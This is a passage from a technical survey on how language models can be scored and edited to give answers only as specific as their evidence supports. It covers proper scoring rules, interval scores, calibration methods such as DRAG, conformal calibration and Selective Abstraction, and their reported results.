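
Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, accept a guess unless another is better on either probability or specificity and no worse on the other. For Latif, this leaves "Yale", "Yale or Harvard", "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" and "one of the four". The method rules out bad guesses without a formula or any judgment about how much information should count. It doesn't rank the four that remain, so a developer who needs one number to train a model still has to decide how to weigh specificity against probability.

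### How people trade accuracy for precision

Psychologists have tried to find out how much accuracy people will give up for a more informative estimate. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. The rankings fitted a model in which people add up accuracy and informativeness.

In one question from *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct number was 159. About 90% preferred "140–150", although only "50–300" contained the right answer. The midpoints of the two ranges miss by similar amounts, 14 and 16, so participants probably preferred "140–150" mostly because it was narrower.

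People also give narrow ranges when they make estimates themselves. In the 1997 study, 43 students answered 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of. Only 43% of the ranges contained the correct answer. To reach 95%, the median student would have had to make every range 17 times as wide.

Yaniv and Foster suggest that people give narrow ranges because they follow the norms of conversation, in which an absurdly wide range is useless, and not because they are overconfident, which is the usual explanation. Another group of 44 students could choose how specific to be, for example by giving a year, a decade or a century. At each level of detail except the coarsest, which covered every possible answer, between 37% and 56% of their answers were correct. If they had always given the most specific answer, only 5% would have been correct. The students gave coarser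 answers when they were less certain, but they still accepted being right only about half the time.

Both explanations can be true. Someone can strike a sensible balance between information and error for casual conversation and still be overconfident if they call the result 95% certain.

Other experiments suggest that the preference for detail is hard to suppress. Yaniv and Foster describe a 1993 study by Bar-Hillel and Neter in which participants predicted, for example, which university department a person belonged to. They often named a department when they could have named the wider faculty, even in a version where the wider answer had a higher expected payoff. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little about a question often gave more detail than their own confidence justified. When "don't know" was an option, people could use it to avoid choosing between a doubtful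 answer and an uninformative one.

These results are a warning about using human preferences as a score. Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener can immediately judge how informative an estimate is, but usually finds out later whether it was accurate. People who rate a model's answers without checking them would probably reward detail too generously.

### How the penalty sets the level of detail

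An evaluator who can check the answers can set the exchange rate explicitly. Suppose that a correct answer earns its information value I, and a wrong one loses a penalty λ. If the model's credence in an answer is P, the expected score is

P × I − λ(1 − P)

The table applies this to a model that is less sure of Einstein's birth date than the one in the earlier example. The information values are the normalised information gains for dates, which assume the listener starts with a 1,000-year interval.

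| Answer | Credence | Information | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −1.70 |
| Month | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.12 | −1.28 |
| Year | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.01 |
| Decade | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Century | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

A reward for truth alone would select the century, the answer with the highest credence. If the score includes information values but no penalty for error, the best answer is the day, although it has a 45% chance of being wrong. With a penalty of 1, the best answer is the year, and with a penalty of 5, it is the decade.

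If abstaining scores 0, the day is best for penalties below 0.18, the year up to 1.95, the decade up to 8.55 and the century up to about 17.8. Above that, the model should abstain. The month is never best for this model, because it is much less informative than the day and only slightly safer.

The same formula shows when a model should add detail. The expected score equals P(I + λ) − λ, so the best answer is the one with the highest P(I + λ). Suppose that a fine answer entails a coarse one. The fine answer scores higher if

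P(fine)/P(coarse) > (I(coarse) + λ)/(I(fine) + λ)

The left side is the model's credence in the fine answer given that the coarse one is true. For the day and the year, this is 0.55/0.90 = 0.61. The right side is 0.54 with no penalty, 0.77 with a penalty of 1 and 0.92 with a penalty of 5. The penalty therefore determines how sure of the day a model must be, given the year, before it should name the day.

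This score can discourage both strategic vagueness and unsupported detail. Suppose that another model has a credence of 0.99 in the day and 0.998 in the year. Even with a penalty of 5, its expected score is 0.94 if it gives the day and 0.53 if it gives only the year, so withholding the day would lower its score. The first model's expected score would be −1.70 if it gave the day. Each model scores highest by giving the detail that its evidence supports, provided that its credences are calibrated.

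The right penalty depends on how much a mistake would harm the person asking, so the formula can't determine it. A penalty of 1 means a wrong answer does as much harm as the exact day does good. For someone idly curious, the harm may be close to zero. Someone about to have the date engraved on a memorial would presumably want a much higher penalty, and would prefer "1879" to a day with a 45% chance of being wrong.

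The score also penalizes a date that is one day off as heavily as one in the wrong century. Partial credit for near misses could address this, but it can also bring back the incentive to guess. If a wrong day in the right year earned the same 0.54 as the year alone, a model that named a day would never score less than one that gave only the year, and would sometimes score more, so models would do best by always naming a day, even when it was a guess.

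### Scoring probabilities instead of one answer

A single answer leaves out most of the information a model has. The first model above could give a 90% probability that the year is right and a 55% probability that the day is right, so that readers can decide how much to rely on each. An evaluator then needs a way to score these probabilities. A *proper scoring rule* gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report their real probabilities, and it is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

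The best-known strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) credits to a 1952 paper by Good. If a forecaster gives probability q(y) to the outcome y that turns out to be true, the score is log q(y). To measure what the forecast adds, an evaluator can subtract the score of a *prior*, the probabilities that the listener started with. Writing the prior as r, the gain is

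log q(y) − log r(y) = log(q(y)/r(y))

Now let p be the forecaster's real probabilities. Averaging the gain over the outcomes that p allows gives

Σ p(y) log(q(y)/r(y)) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/r(y)) − Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

This is true because log(q/r) = log(p/r) − log(p/q). Both sums on the right are Kullback–Leibler divergences, written KL, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. A divergence is zero if the two sets are the same and positive otherwise. The identity can therefore be written as

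expected gain = KL(p‖r) − KL(p‖q)

The first term is the information that the forecaster has beyond the prior. The second is the penalty for misreporting it. The forecaster's choice of report affects only the second term, which is lowest when q = p. Understating and overstating confidence both reduce the expected gain.

The liquid in Olsson's example illustrates this. The forecaster's real probabilities are 90% for red, 9% for white and 1% for blue, and the listener's prior is one third for each.

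| Report (red, white, blue) | Information held | Cost of misreporting | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9%, 1% | 1.07 bits | 0 | 1.07 bits |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.07 bits | 0.34 bits | 0.73 bits |
| One third each | 1.07 bits | 1.07 bits | 0 |
| 99.8%, 0.1%, 0.1% | 1.07 bits | 0.48 bits | 0.59 bits |
| 100%, 0, 0 | 1.07 bits | infinite | minus infinity |

The logarithm already penalizes errors, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a penalty. A forecaster who says "red" with complete certainty gains 1.58 bits if right and loses an infinite amount if wrong.

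Suppose a speaker asserts a claim A with certainty and otherwise leaves the prior r unchanged. If A is true, the gain in logarithmic score is −log r(A), which equals Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf(A). Their measure gives the gain from a true statement, and the logarithmic score adds a penalty for a false one.

Speakers can limit that penalty by stating their confidence. Suppose 1,000 years are equally likely under the prior, and a model gives 1879 as Einstein's birth year with 90% confidence. It gains 9.8 bits if the year is right and loses 3.3 bits if it is wrong. At 99.9% confidence, it would gain only 0.15 bits more if right but lose 6.6 bits more if wrong.

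Honest reporting is optimal under every strictly proper scoring rule, but the rules penalize errors differently. The Brier score uses squared differences between probabilities and outcomes, so its losses are bounded. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) notes that such differences can change what a model learns from a limited number of examples.

The choice of scoring rule also matters when an evaluator adds the score to a reward for correct answers, a combination that *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) examines. Suppose a model gives one answer and its confidence in that answer, and earns 1 point if the answer is correct plus a proper score for the confidence. With the logarithmic score in natural units, a model that is 50% sure of its best answer has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better by deliberately giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and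 reporting a confidence of 0, which earns a reward of 0.

With the Brier score, the honest model's expected total is p − p(1 − p) = p², where p is its chance of being correct. This rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be correct. But a score can be proper for confidence and still reward a bad choice of answer.

A proper score also can't make a model well informed. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, distinguishes a reporting gap from an information gap. The reporting gap is the difference between a model's forecast and what the material it has gathered supports. The information gap is the difference between what that material supports and what all the documents available at the time would support. Honest reporting closes only the reporting gap, and the model has to do more research to close the information gap.

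### Scoring a range of numbers

Many questions have numerical answers, and people often reply with a range. An evaluator might ask for ranges that have a 90% chance of containing the truth and check whether about 90% of them do. A forecaster could pass this test without giving any information by answering nine questions with "between zero and infinity" and the tenth with an obviously wrong range.

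The *interval score*, which the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery discussed in a 2007 article on proper scoring rules, prevents this by charging for width as well as for misses. Let the range run from l to u, let y be the true value, and let a be the share of ranges that may miss, which is 0.1 for a 90% range. The score, where lower is better, is

(u − l) + (2/a) × (the distance from y to the nearest end, if y is outside the range)

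Suppose a forecaster extends the upper end of the range by one unit. This always adds 1 to the penalty, but it subtracts 2/a if the true value lies beyond the new end. Extending the range improves the expected score as long as the chance of the true value lying there is more than a/2, and the same is true of the lower end. The best 90% range therefore has a 5% chance of falling below the true value and a 5% chance of falling above it. A forecaster who gives a wider or narrower range expects a worse score.

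The two estimates of UN membership show how the required confidence acts as a penalty.

| Estimate (truth: 159) | 50% range | 90% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140–150 | 46 | 190 | 370 |
| 50–300 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

The narrow range misses the truth by only 9 countries, so it has the better interval score at any confidence level below about 92.5%, including 50% and 90%. At 95% it scores worse. The participants who preferred it were therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

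Unlike the penalty table, the interval score penalizes a far miss more than a near one. But it measures width in ordinary units, so narrowing a range from 1,000 years to 900 reduces the width penalty as much as narrowing it from 101 years to 1. For quantities whose plausible values differ by factors of ten or more, an evaluator can take logarithms of the true value and both ends of the range before scoring. Halving the ratio between the two ends then always reduces the width penalty by the same amount.

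### Scoring prose by what its readers can predict

Most answers from language models are neither ranges nor lists of probabilities. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, found a way to apply proper scoring to prose by scoring the reader instead of the text. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a passage in response to an open-ended request.
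2. A reader receives a related question that the passage may help to answer.
3. The reader uses the passage to give a probability to each possible answer.
4. The passage earns the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer.

In one example, a doctor reads a clinical note written by a model and estimates which condition the patient has. If the note leads the doctor to give the correct diagnosis a probability of 80%, the note scores log 0.8. A note that named the wrong condition with certainty would score very badly, and so would one too vague to help. A note that said "60% likely to be condition A, though B or C are possible" would let the doctor make a sensible forecast even if the model didn't know the answer.

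This approach also avoids some of the problems with counting claims. Truisms and repetition shouldn't change the reader's forecast, so they add nothing to the score. The evaluator doesn't need to split the passage into claims or decide how specific each one is.

Human readers would be too slow for training, so Band and colleagues trained a substitute from two language models. One lists the possible answers a passage mentions, and the other gives each a probability. The second model considers each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 1, and a passage could score well by making several rival answers look nearly certain. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtract a penalty for any difference between the sum and 1, which makes the score strictly proper again.

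They used this score to train Meta's Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on trivia questions. They compared it with a version of the same model trained only to include correct answers. People who read paragraphs from the model trained with the score made much better-calibrated forecasts, and their preferred answers were correct at least as often. The improvement carried over to questions about science and medicine, which the model had not seen in training.

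Band and colleagues measured this success by calibration and accuracy rather than the logarithmic score, which was infinite when readers gave the correct answer a probability of zero, as they sometimes did. They acknowledge that calibration alone is a weak test. A model that is right 60% of the time could state 60% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but readers couldn't tell which answers to trust. The new model passed a stricter test, since it used a wide range of confidence levels and was right about as often as each one implied.

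A test on biographies gave less clear results. Band and colleagues counted supported claims, as FActScore does, and found that an early version of their model was more accurate than the one trained for correctness. They attribute the early version's higher accuracy to its larger share of less precise claims, so it may have scored better partly by saying less.

Later researchers have used the reader's change of mind as the score, which is the logarithmic score against a prior. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a model that is unsure what a user wants can ask a question. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the user's real goal after the reply, minus the same logarithm before it. Bayes' theorem shows that this equals

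log(P(reply given the real goal)/P(reply))

A reply scores high if it is likely only when the user has that particular goal, and scores zero if it is equally likely whatever the user's goal, because the ratio is then 1.

*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the same principle to models that work in a team. The reward for each statement is the number of bits by which it raises the other models' probability for the correct answer, so a statement they have already received gets no reward. This term never lowers the score of a supported statement or raises the score of an unsupported one.

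Some similar measures do not protect against falsehood. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) proposes measuring an utterance's relevance by the divergence between the hearer's probabilities before and after it. This measures how much the hearer's beliefs change, but a convincing lie can change them as much as the truth can.

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) rewards a model's reasoning based on the probability a second model then gives to the correct choice between images. This part of the reward is zero for any probability of 0.5 or less, so reasoning that leaves the second model undecided scores the same as reasoning that leads it to the wrong answer.

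### Priors, stakes and simulated readers

Every score in this section depends on what the evaluator assumes about the listener. With the logarithmic score, the prior doesn't affect which report is best, because it changes the gain by the same amount whatever the forecaster says. The prior does affect comparisons between questions, as it does with other measures in bits.

The starting interval can also change the best answer in the penalty table. With a penalty of 1.8, the model should give the year if the listener starts with an interval of 1,000 years, but the decade if the interval is 10,000 years, because vague answers then earn relatively more.

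Bits also don't measure how much the information matters. Raising the probability of the correct diagnosis from 1% to 2% earns one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 100%. The second change would usually matter much more to a patient, but the first could matter more if it prompts a test for a dangerous disease. Band and colleagues argue that calibrated probabilities let each user combine the forecast with their own judgment of how bad each mistake would be. This is an advantage over a fixed penalty, but it requires users to turn a paragraph into probabilities and weigh them sensibly.

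A true statement can also lower a reader's chance of getting the right answer. In *PrimeX* (2025), people explained some of their opinions, and a language model used each explanation to predict their answers to other questions. The explanations often made the predictions worse. A single negative score is therefore weak evidence that a statement was false or useless, and an evaluator needs to average over many questions.

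Simulated readers have their own problems, as Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) found in *KnowledgeGain* when they measured how much people learn from science news. They asked 30 students six questions about each of 30 research topics, before and after reading a news article, an abstract or a social media post. The score was the rise in the percentage of correct answers. The median was about 60 points for news and 50 for abstracts, a difference that was not statistically significant, and much lower for social media posts.

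When Soós and colleagues replaced the students with a language model, it answered too many questions correctly and never chose "I do not know". Telling it to act like a particular kind of student made little difference. The results became more realistic when the model had to answer from a short memory summary and give a probability for each option, including "I do not know". It still showed more knowledge than the students before reading, and was too likely to choose "I do not know" after reading a social media post.

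If a simulated reader can already answer the question without the text, a vague text will score as well as a specific one, because neither changes the reader's forecast. Confident wording will raise the score of a true claim if the simulated reader treats everything in the text as true, even when a real reader would have doubted the claim. Band and colleagues tried to limit such errors by telling readers to ignore what they already knew and by penalising the model during training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. They also checked the results with human readers, which remains the most direct way to find out whether a higher score means people are better informed.

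## Choosing how specific to be when answering

The penalty formula gives the best level of detail for a model whose credences are known. Developers can't read a model's credences directly, so they have to estimate them before choosing a level of detail. Most of the methods below do this without further training, by editing the model's output.

### Estimating a model's confidence

Researchers mainly use three signals of confidence:

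- **Agreement.** A program asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the replies, and counts how many match.
- **Stated confidence.** The model rates a claim from 0 to 100.
- **Token probability.** A program averages the log-probabilities of the words in a claim, or asks the model whether the claim is true and reads off the probability of the reply "True".

Measuring agreement among samples became popular after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) found that, on school mathematics problems, the share of samples with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy. It doesn't require access to a model's internal probabilities, but it multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

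*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* found that stated confidence was slightly better than average log-probability at ranking correct claims above incorrect ones. The probability of "True" ranked them correctly only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. Stated confidence still misordered about one pair in four, and those errors carry over to every method that relies on it.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

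Agreement between samples is misleading if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, as Gemma did when it placed Jomo Kenyatta's death in Nairobi. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that has the same meaning as all 15 further samples.

Althoubi (2026) summarises the evidence in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Semantic entropy ranked inconsistent errors as more doubtful than correct answers 88% of the time, but did so for self-consistent errors only 46% of the time. Another study found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. However, those data came from students' runs, which did not record the exact model version.

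Althoubi also tested whether reasoning before answering makes the problem worse. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so the test could compare each model with itself. The measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives n wrong answers, and n_a of them give the particular answer a, this chance is

Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

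where the sum runs over the different wrong answers. If three of four wrong answers match, it is 6/12 = 0.5.

In tests of two model sizes on five problem sets, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the rate of matching for the smaller model rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so majority voting did not become less useful overall. But when a reasoning model is wrong, disagreement among its answers may be less likely to reveal the error. The problems were all mathematical or multiple-choice, so the size of the effect for questions about dates and places is unknown.

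Token probability can also be a misleading confidence signal. When the smaller Qwen3 model gave its answer a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but less likely to be correct with reasoning on. Developers therefore need to check a confidence signal against real answers from the same model in the same mode.

### Returning what several answers share

A model's answers to the same question can disagree and still have something in common. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the birth date of the economist Mark Bils, its replies included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three dates are wrong, but the year is right.

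Their method, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG), samples several answers and then prompts a language model to write the most specific answer consistent with all of them. For Bils, this should be "1958", whereas choosing the most common sample would have given one of the wrong dates. If the samples share nothing meaningful, DRAG outputs "I don't know".

Yona and colleagues tested DRAG on the GRANOLA questions. With ordinary decoding, half of the answers from Google's PaLM 2-M were wrong. DRAG and several methods that let the model abstain all reduced the error rate to between 35% and 37%. With the abstention methods, the model replied "I don't know" to as many as 20% of questions. With DRAG, it did so for 7%, and about 20% of its answers were correct but coarse, compared with about 5% for the other methods.

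DRAG also appears to have reduced the share of answers that were correct at the finest level, from about 45% to about 37%. These figures come from subtracting the other categories from 100%.

If an answer must be consistent with every sample, a single stray sample can make it vaguer. Suppose each sample has an independent 95% chance of giving 1879 as Einstein's birth year. The chance that all 20 samples do so is only 36%, so the answer would usually be vaguer than the year. Ellinger and Groh, who use agreement among samples to prepare training answers, require only 16 of 20 samples to support a value. In this example, the year would pass that test 99.7% of the time. The looser rule also lets through more errors, because up to four samples can contradict the answer.

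Neither rule helps with a self-consistent error. If every sample says Nairobi, DRAG returns Nairobi at full specificity.

DRAG's accuracy also stayed fairly steady for obscure people and places, while accuracy at the finest level of detail fell steeply. Yona and colleagues take this to mean that models have coarse knowledge even of rare subjects. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, since a name alone can suggest a country.

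### Setting the level of vagueness on calibration data

DRAG has no setting that corresponds to a particular error rate. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, add one by checking different levels of vagueness on questions with known answers. Jiang also led the work on the CORE filter, and this method uses the same idea of content as the possibilities that a claim leaves open. It has five steps:

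1. The program samples 100 answers to a question and groups those with the same meaning.
2. It starts a set with the most common answer.
3. It adds the other answers in order of similarity, producing a series of larger and larger sets. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often.
4. For each set, a language model writes a claim that fits the answers inside it and excludes those outside.
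5. A statistical test on the calibration questions determines how many of the 100 samples a set must cover.

The prompt for the fourth step gives the example of the best footballer of all time. If the set contains Pelé, Maradona and Messi but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff, the claim is that the best player comes from South America. Adding answers by similarity makes such summaries possible, since a set that includes 2016 and 2020 but not 2019 has no natural description.

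The prompt presents the set of answers as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken. Without this framing, the language model often ignored wrong answers, so its claim no longer described what the first model believed.

Let λ be the number of samples that a set must cover, and R(λ) the error rate of the resulting claims on new questions. For each λ, the test starts from the hypothesis that R(λ) exceeds a chosen limit ε. It accepts λ only if errors on the calibration questions are rare enough to reject that hypothesis. The guarantee for the chosen λ is

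P(R(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the accepted chance that the calibration questions were unrepresentative. A simple version of such a test shows the margin required. With 2,000 calibration questions and an α of 0.05, a single level of vagueness needs an observed error rate of about 17.3% or less to certify a limit of 20%.

The guarantee limits the average error rate over questions like those used for calibration. A particular answer can still have more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and answers about obscure people could be wrong far more often than that if answers about famous people are wrong less often. The guarantee does not apply to a different mix of questions.

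Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Meta's Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions written to be hard for GPT-4. Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range and close to its lower edge, so the answers were not much vaguer than the error limit required. But the limits allowed between 55% and 95% of answers to be wrong, because the small model knew so few of the correct ones. The guarantee also held on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches on which the model did better.

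Asking the same model to make its answers vaguer worked much less well. It tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" whatever confidence level the prompt specified.

Jiang and colleagues told the grader to accept any generalisation of the reference answer as correct, because they did not want to mark answers wrong for being general. The grader is told to accept "Something" when the answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question asks who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A system that gave such replies to every question would satisfy the guarantee for any limit.

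A model they trained to rewrite claims sometimes produced this kind of filler. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, it kept the full date when asked for a guess and gave only the year when asked to be somewhat confident. When asked to be confident, it wrote that Díaz was born on a day that is not a common birthdate. The original claim does not entail that statement, so the rewrite is not even a coarsening.

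### Adjusting each claim in a long answer

A long answer may contain dozens of claims with different levels of support, so no single level of vagueness suits them all. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard showed it crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken the first such pictures nearly two decades earlier. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* points out that the claim would have been true if Bard had said only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets.

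The paper's method, *Selective Abstraction*, makes changes like this one:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The same model splits it into atomic claims.
3. It states its confidence in each claim.
4. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of less specific versions and states its confidence in each. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" becomes "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe".
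5. A program selects the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there is none.
6. The model combines the selected claims into a new text.

The prompt for the fourth step tells the model that a claim must be at least as probable as any claim that entails it, which makes its stated credences more coherent. In a manual check of 582 steps on these ladders, 96% were valid coarsenings. Judges using a language model found that the final texts from the rewriting step fully preserved about 96% of the selected claims.

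Raising the threshold makes an answer safer but less informative. The next table shows this for an answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge by the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. *Risk* is the share of claims that Wikipedia does not support. *Coverage* is the share of the original information that remains, according to the entity-count measure.

| Confidence threshold | Risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
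| None | 54.7% | 100% |
| 90 | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| 95 | 25.8% | 49.4% |

At a threshold of 90, "1.1 million videos" became "more than one million videos", a sensible change that loses little information. At 95, the text contained the claim that Beyoncé "joined an online activity", which is too vague to be of much use.

### How much better coarsening is than deletion

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a *risk-coverage curve*. A method is better if its curve is lower, because it then makes fewer errors while keeping the same amount of information. If R(φ) is the risk at coverage φ, the area under the curve,

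AURC = ∫ R(φ) dφ

summarises the whole curve in one number, and lower values are better.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* compared Selective Abstraction with a method that deletes claims below the threshold, using five models on the FActScore biographies and 76 questions from LongFact. For each comparison, it calculated the area over the range of coverage that both methods reached.

| Prompts | Model | Area, deletion | Area, abstraction | Reduction |
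|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 35.6% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 26.3% |
| | Average of five models | 47.2 | 38.5 | 20.7% |
| LongFact | GPT-5.2 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 10.7% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 36.4 | 29.0 | 20.4% |
| | Average of five models | 25.8 | 22.1 | 13.2% |

Areas are multiplied by 100, and the average reduction is the mean of the five models' percentages. A 20.7% reduction in area means that risk, averaged across the range of coverage, was about a fifth lower, not that there were 20.7 percentage points fewer errors.

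The ladder accounts for only part of the benefit. Another version let the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without preparing a ladder. Selective Abstraction's area was only 7.1% smaller than this version's on FActScore and 8.3% smaller on LongFact, and it did slightly worse on gpt-oss-120b's biographies. Working claim by claim seems to matter more than the exact method of generating alternatives.

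Methods that treated the answer as a whole did worse than Selective Abstraction. At the same coverage, a version of DRAG that combined five complete answers had a risk 16 percentage points higher on FActScore and 26 points higher on LongFact. Telling a model to answer at a level of detail that fits its uncertainty resulted in a risk 12 points higher on FActScore and 10 points higher on LongFact. Adding a numerical threshold to that instruction made no consistent difference.

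Selective Abstraction does not make a poorly calibrated model reliable. In a test on ten biographies, editing with a threshold of 80 lowered gpt-oss-120b's risk from 81% to only 64%, though the model had supposedly expressed at least 80% confidence in every remaining claim. Some of those claims may have been true and just missing from Wikipedia, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Editing also raised the average time per answer from 109 to 281 seconds.

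A developer can correct for overconfidence by choosing the threshold from results on a calibration set instead of taking the stated percentages literally. For each claim in the set, a program finds the lowest threshold at which the selected version is correct. To aim for a 10% risk of error with 999 claims, it uses the 900th lowest of these values, because about 90% of similar claims should be correct at that threshold.

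*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* proves that, with high probability, the resulting risk is within a calculable margin of the target. The proof assumes that new claims resemble the calibration claims and that their order doesn't matter. Claims from the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, so 1,000 claims from 20 biographies are weaker evidence than 1,000 unrelated ones. In repeated tests, the average risk was close to the target, but individual results varied. Thresholds chosen on LongFact gave a less favourable trade-off on biographies.

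### Keeping, coarsening or omitting a claim

*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* uses a simpler form of claim-by-claim editing, with one coarser version of each claim instead of several. A program scores how well the evidence supports each version. It keeps the original if the original's score passes one threshold, uses the coarser version if that version's score passes another, and otherwise omits the claim. If the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but doesn't confirm the year, the program can remove only the year.

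The evaluation gives a supported claim 1 point if it keeps its original specificity and 0.6 if it is coarsened. An omitted claim gets 0, and an unsupported claim gets −1. The answer's utility is the average score over all the original claims. This is the earlier penalty formula with a penalty of 1 and only two possible information values.

The weight of 0.6 is arbitrary, and it affects how often coarsening a claim raises its expected score. If the original claim has probability p of being supported, its expected score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A coarse version that is certain to be supported scores 0.6, so the original is better only if p is above 0.8. The cutoff would be 0.65 with a weight of 0.3 and 0.95 with a weight of 0.9. The weight is also the same however much detail is lost, so replacing "14 March 1879" with "1879" or with "some time in the past" would score 0.6 either way.

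In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered all 2,280 LongFact prompts, producing 11,705 claims. The program used separate calibration prompts to choose its pair of thresholds. It picked the pair with the highest utility among those whose 95% upper confidence bound on the share of unsupported claims was at most 10%. In the next table, "specificity kept" is the average weight of the claims, with omitted claims counting as 0.

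| Method | Supported, of claims kept | Specificity kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Abstaining from whole answers | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Deleting doubtful claims | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or omit | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |
| The same with perfect knowledge of support | 100% | 93.6% | 0.936 |

Abstaining from whole answers did worse than no editing because it discarded many good claims along with the bad ones. Most of the improvement from claim-level control came from deleting claims, which alone raised utility to 0.902.

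The method kept 11,085 claims in some form, with a combined weight of about 10,980. Each coarsened claim lowers that weight by 0.4, so the method coarsened only about 260 claims, or 2% of the original total. About 245 of these were supported. With the same claims coarsened, the method would still have beaten deletion at any weight above about 0.07, so the choice of 0.6 affects the size of its advantage more than whether it has one.

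GPT-5.4's drafts were already 92% supported, so coarsening had little to fix. It could matter more for a model with more claims that are only partly correct, as it did for several of the models used to test Selective Abstraction.

### Letting the user choose the level of accuracy

Someone brainstorming may accept more errors than someone preparing medical advice, in return for more ideas. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a target for the share of facts in an answer that should be correct, such as 90%.

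Gong and colleagues' program starts with an ordinary biography, splits it into facts, and ranks them by the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked about each one. It then deletes the least probable facts until the share of remaining facts that Wikipedia supports reaches a target. They repeated this for targets from 10% to 100% and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the results, so that the model could respond to a target directly. The table shows how many of its biographies of new people met each target.

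| Target | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% correct | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% correct | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Instructions alone did not help. Training helped, but more than three quarters of the biographies still missed their accuracy target at every level shown, so a user who asked for 90% accuracy would usually not get it.

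The trained model met the strictest target more often than the easier ones, probably because it gave fewer and safer facts when the target was 100% and included more doubtful ones when the target was 80% or 90%. Leaving facts out is the natural way for it to comply, since its training examples deleted doubtful facts and never showed it how to make them less specific, such as by replacing a doubtful date with just the year.

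The instruction is also ambiguous. It calls for information the model is, for example, 90% certain of, but the test checks whether 90% of the facts in each biography are correct. Even a perfectly calibrated model that assigned 90% probability to each of ten independent facts would get at least nine right only 74% of the time.

Gong and colleagues measure informativeness by counting factual claims, including incorrect ones. At the same level of accuracy, the trained model usually made more claims than the untrained one. The count doesn't measure whether those claims were specific or useful, and a biography with only one truism would meet the 100% target.

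### Why a limit on errors needs a measure of detail

All of these methods can lower the error rate by making answers less informative, so a low error rate alone does not show that a method has chosen the right level of detail. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* includes a smaller test that compares fixed thresholds with calibrated ones. The fixed thresholds had a slightly lower error rate, with 99.6% of the claims in the edited answers supported, compared with 99.3% for the calibrated ones. But they kept only 59% of the specificity, while the calibrated thresholds kept 94%. The totals imply that the fixed thresholds made about 686 of the 721 remaining claims less specific.

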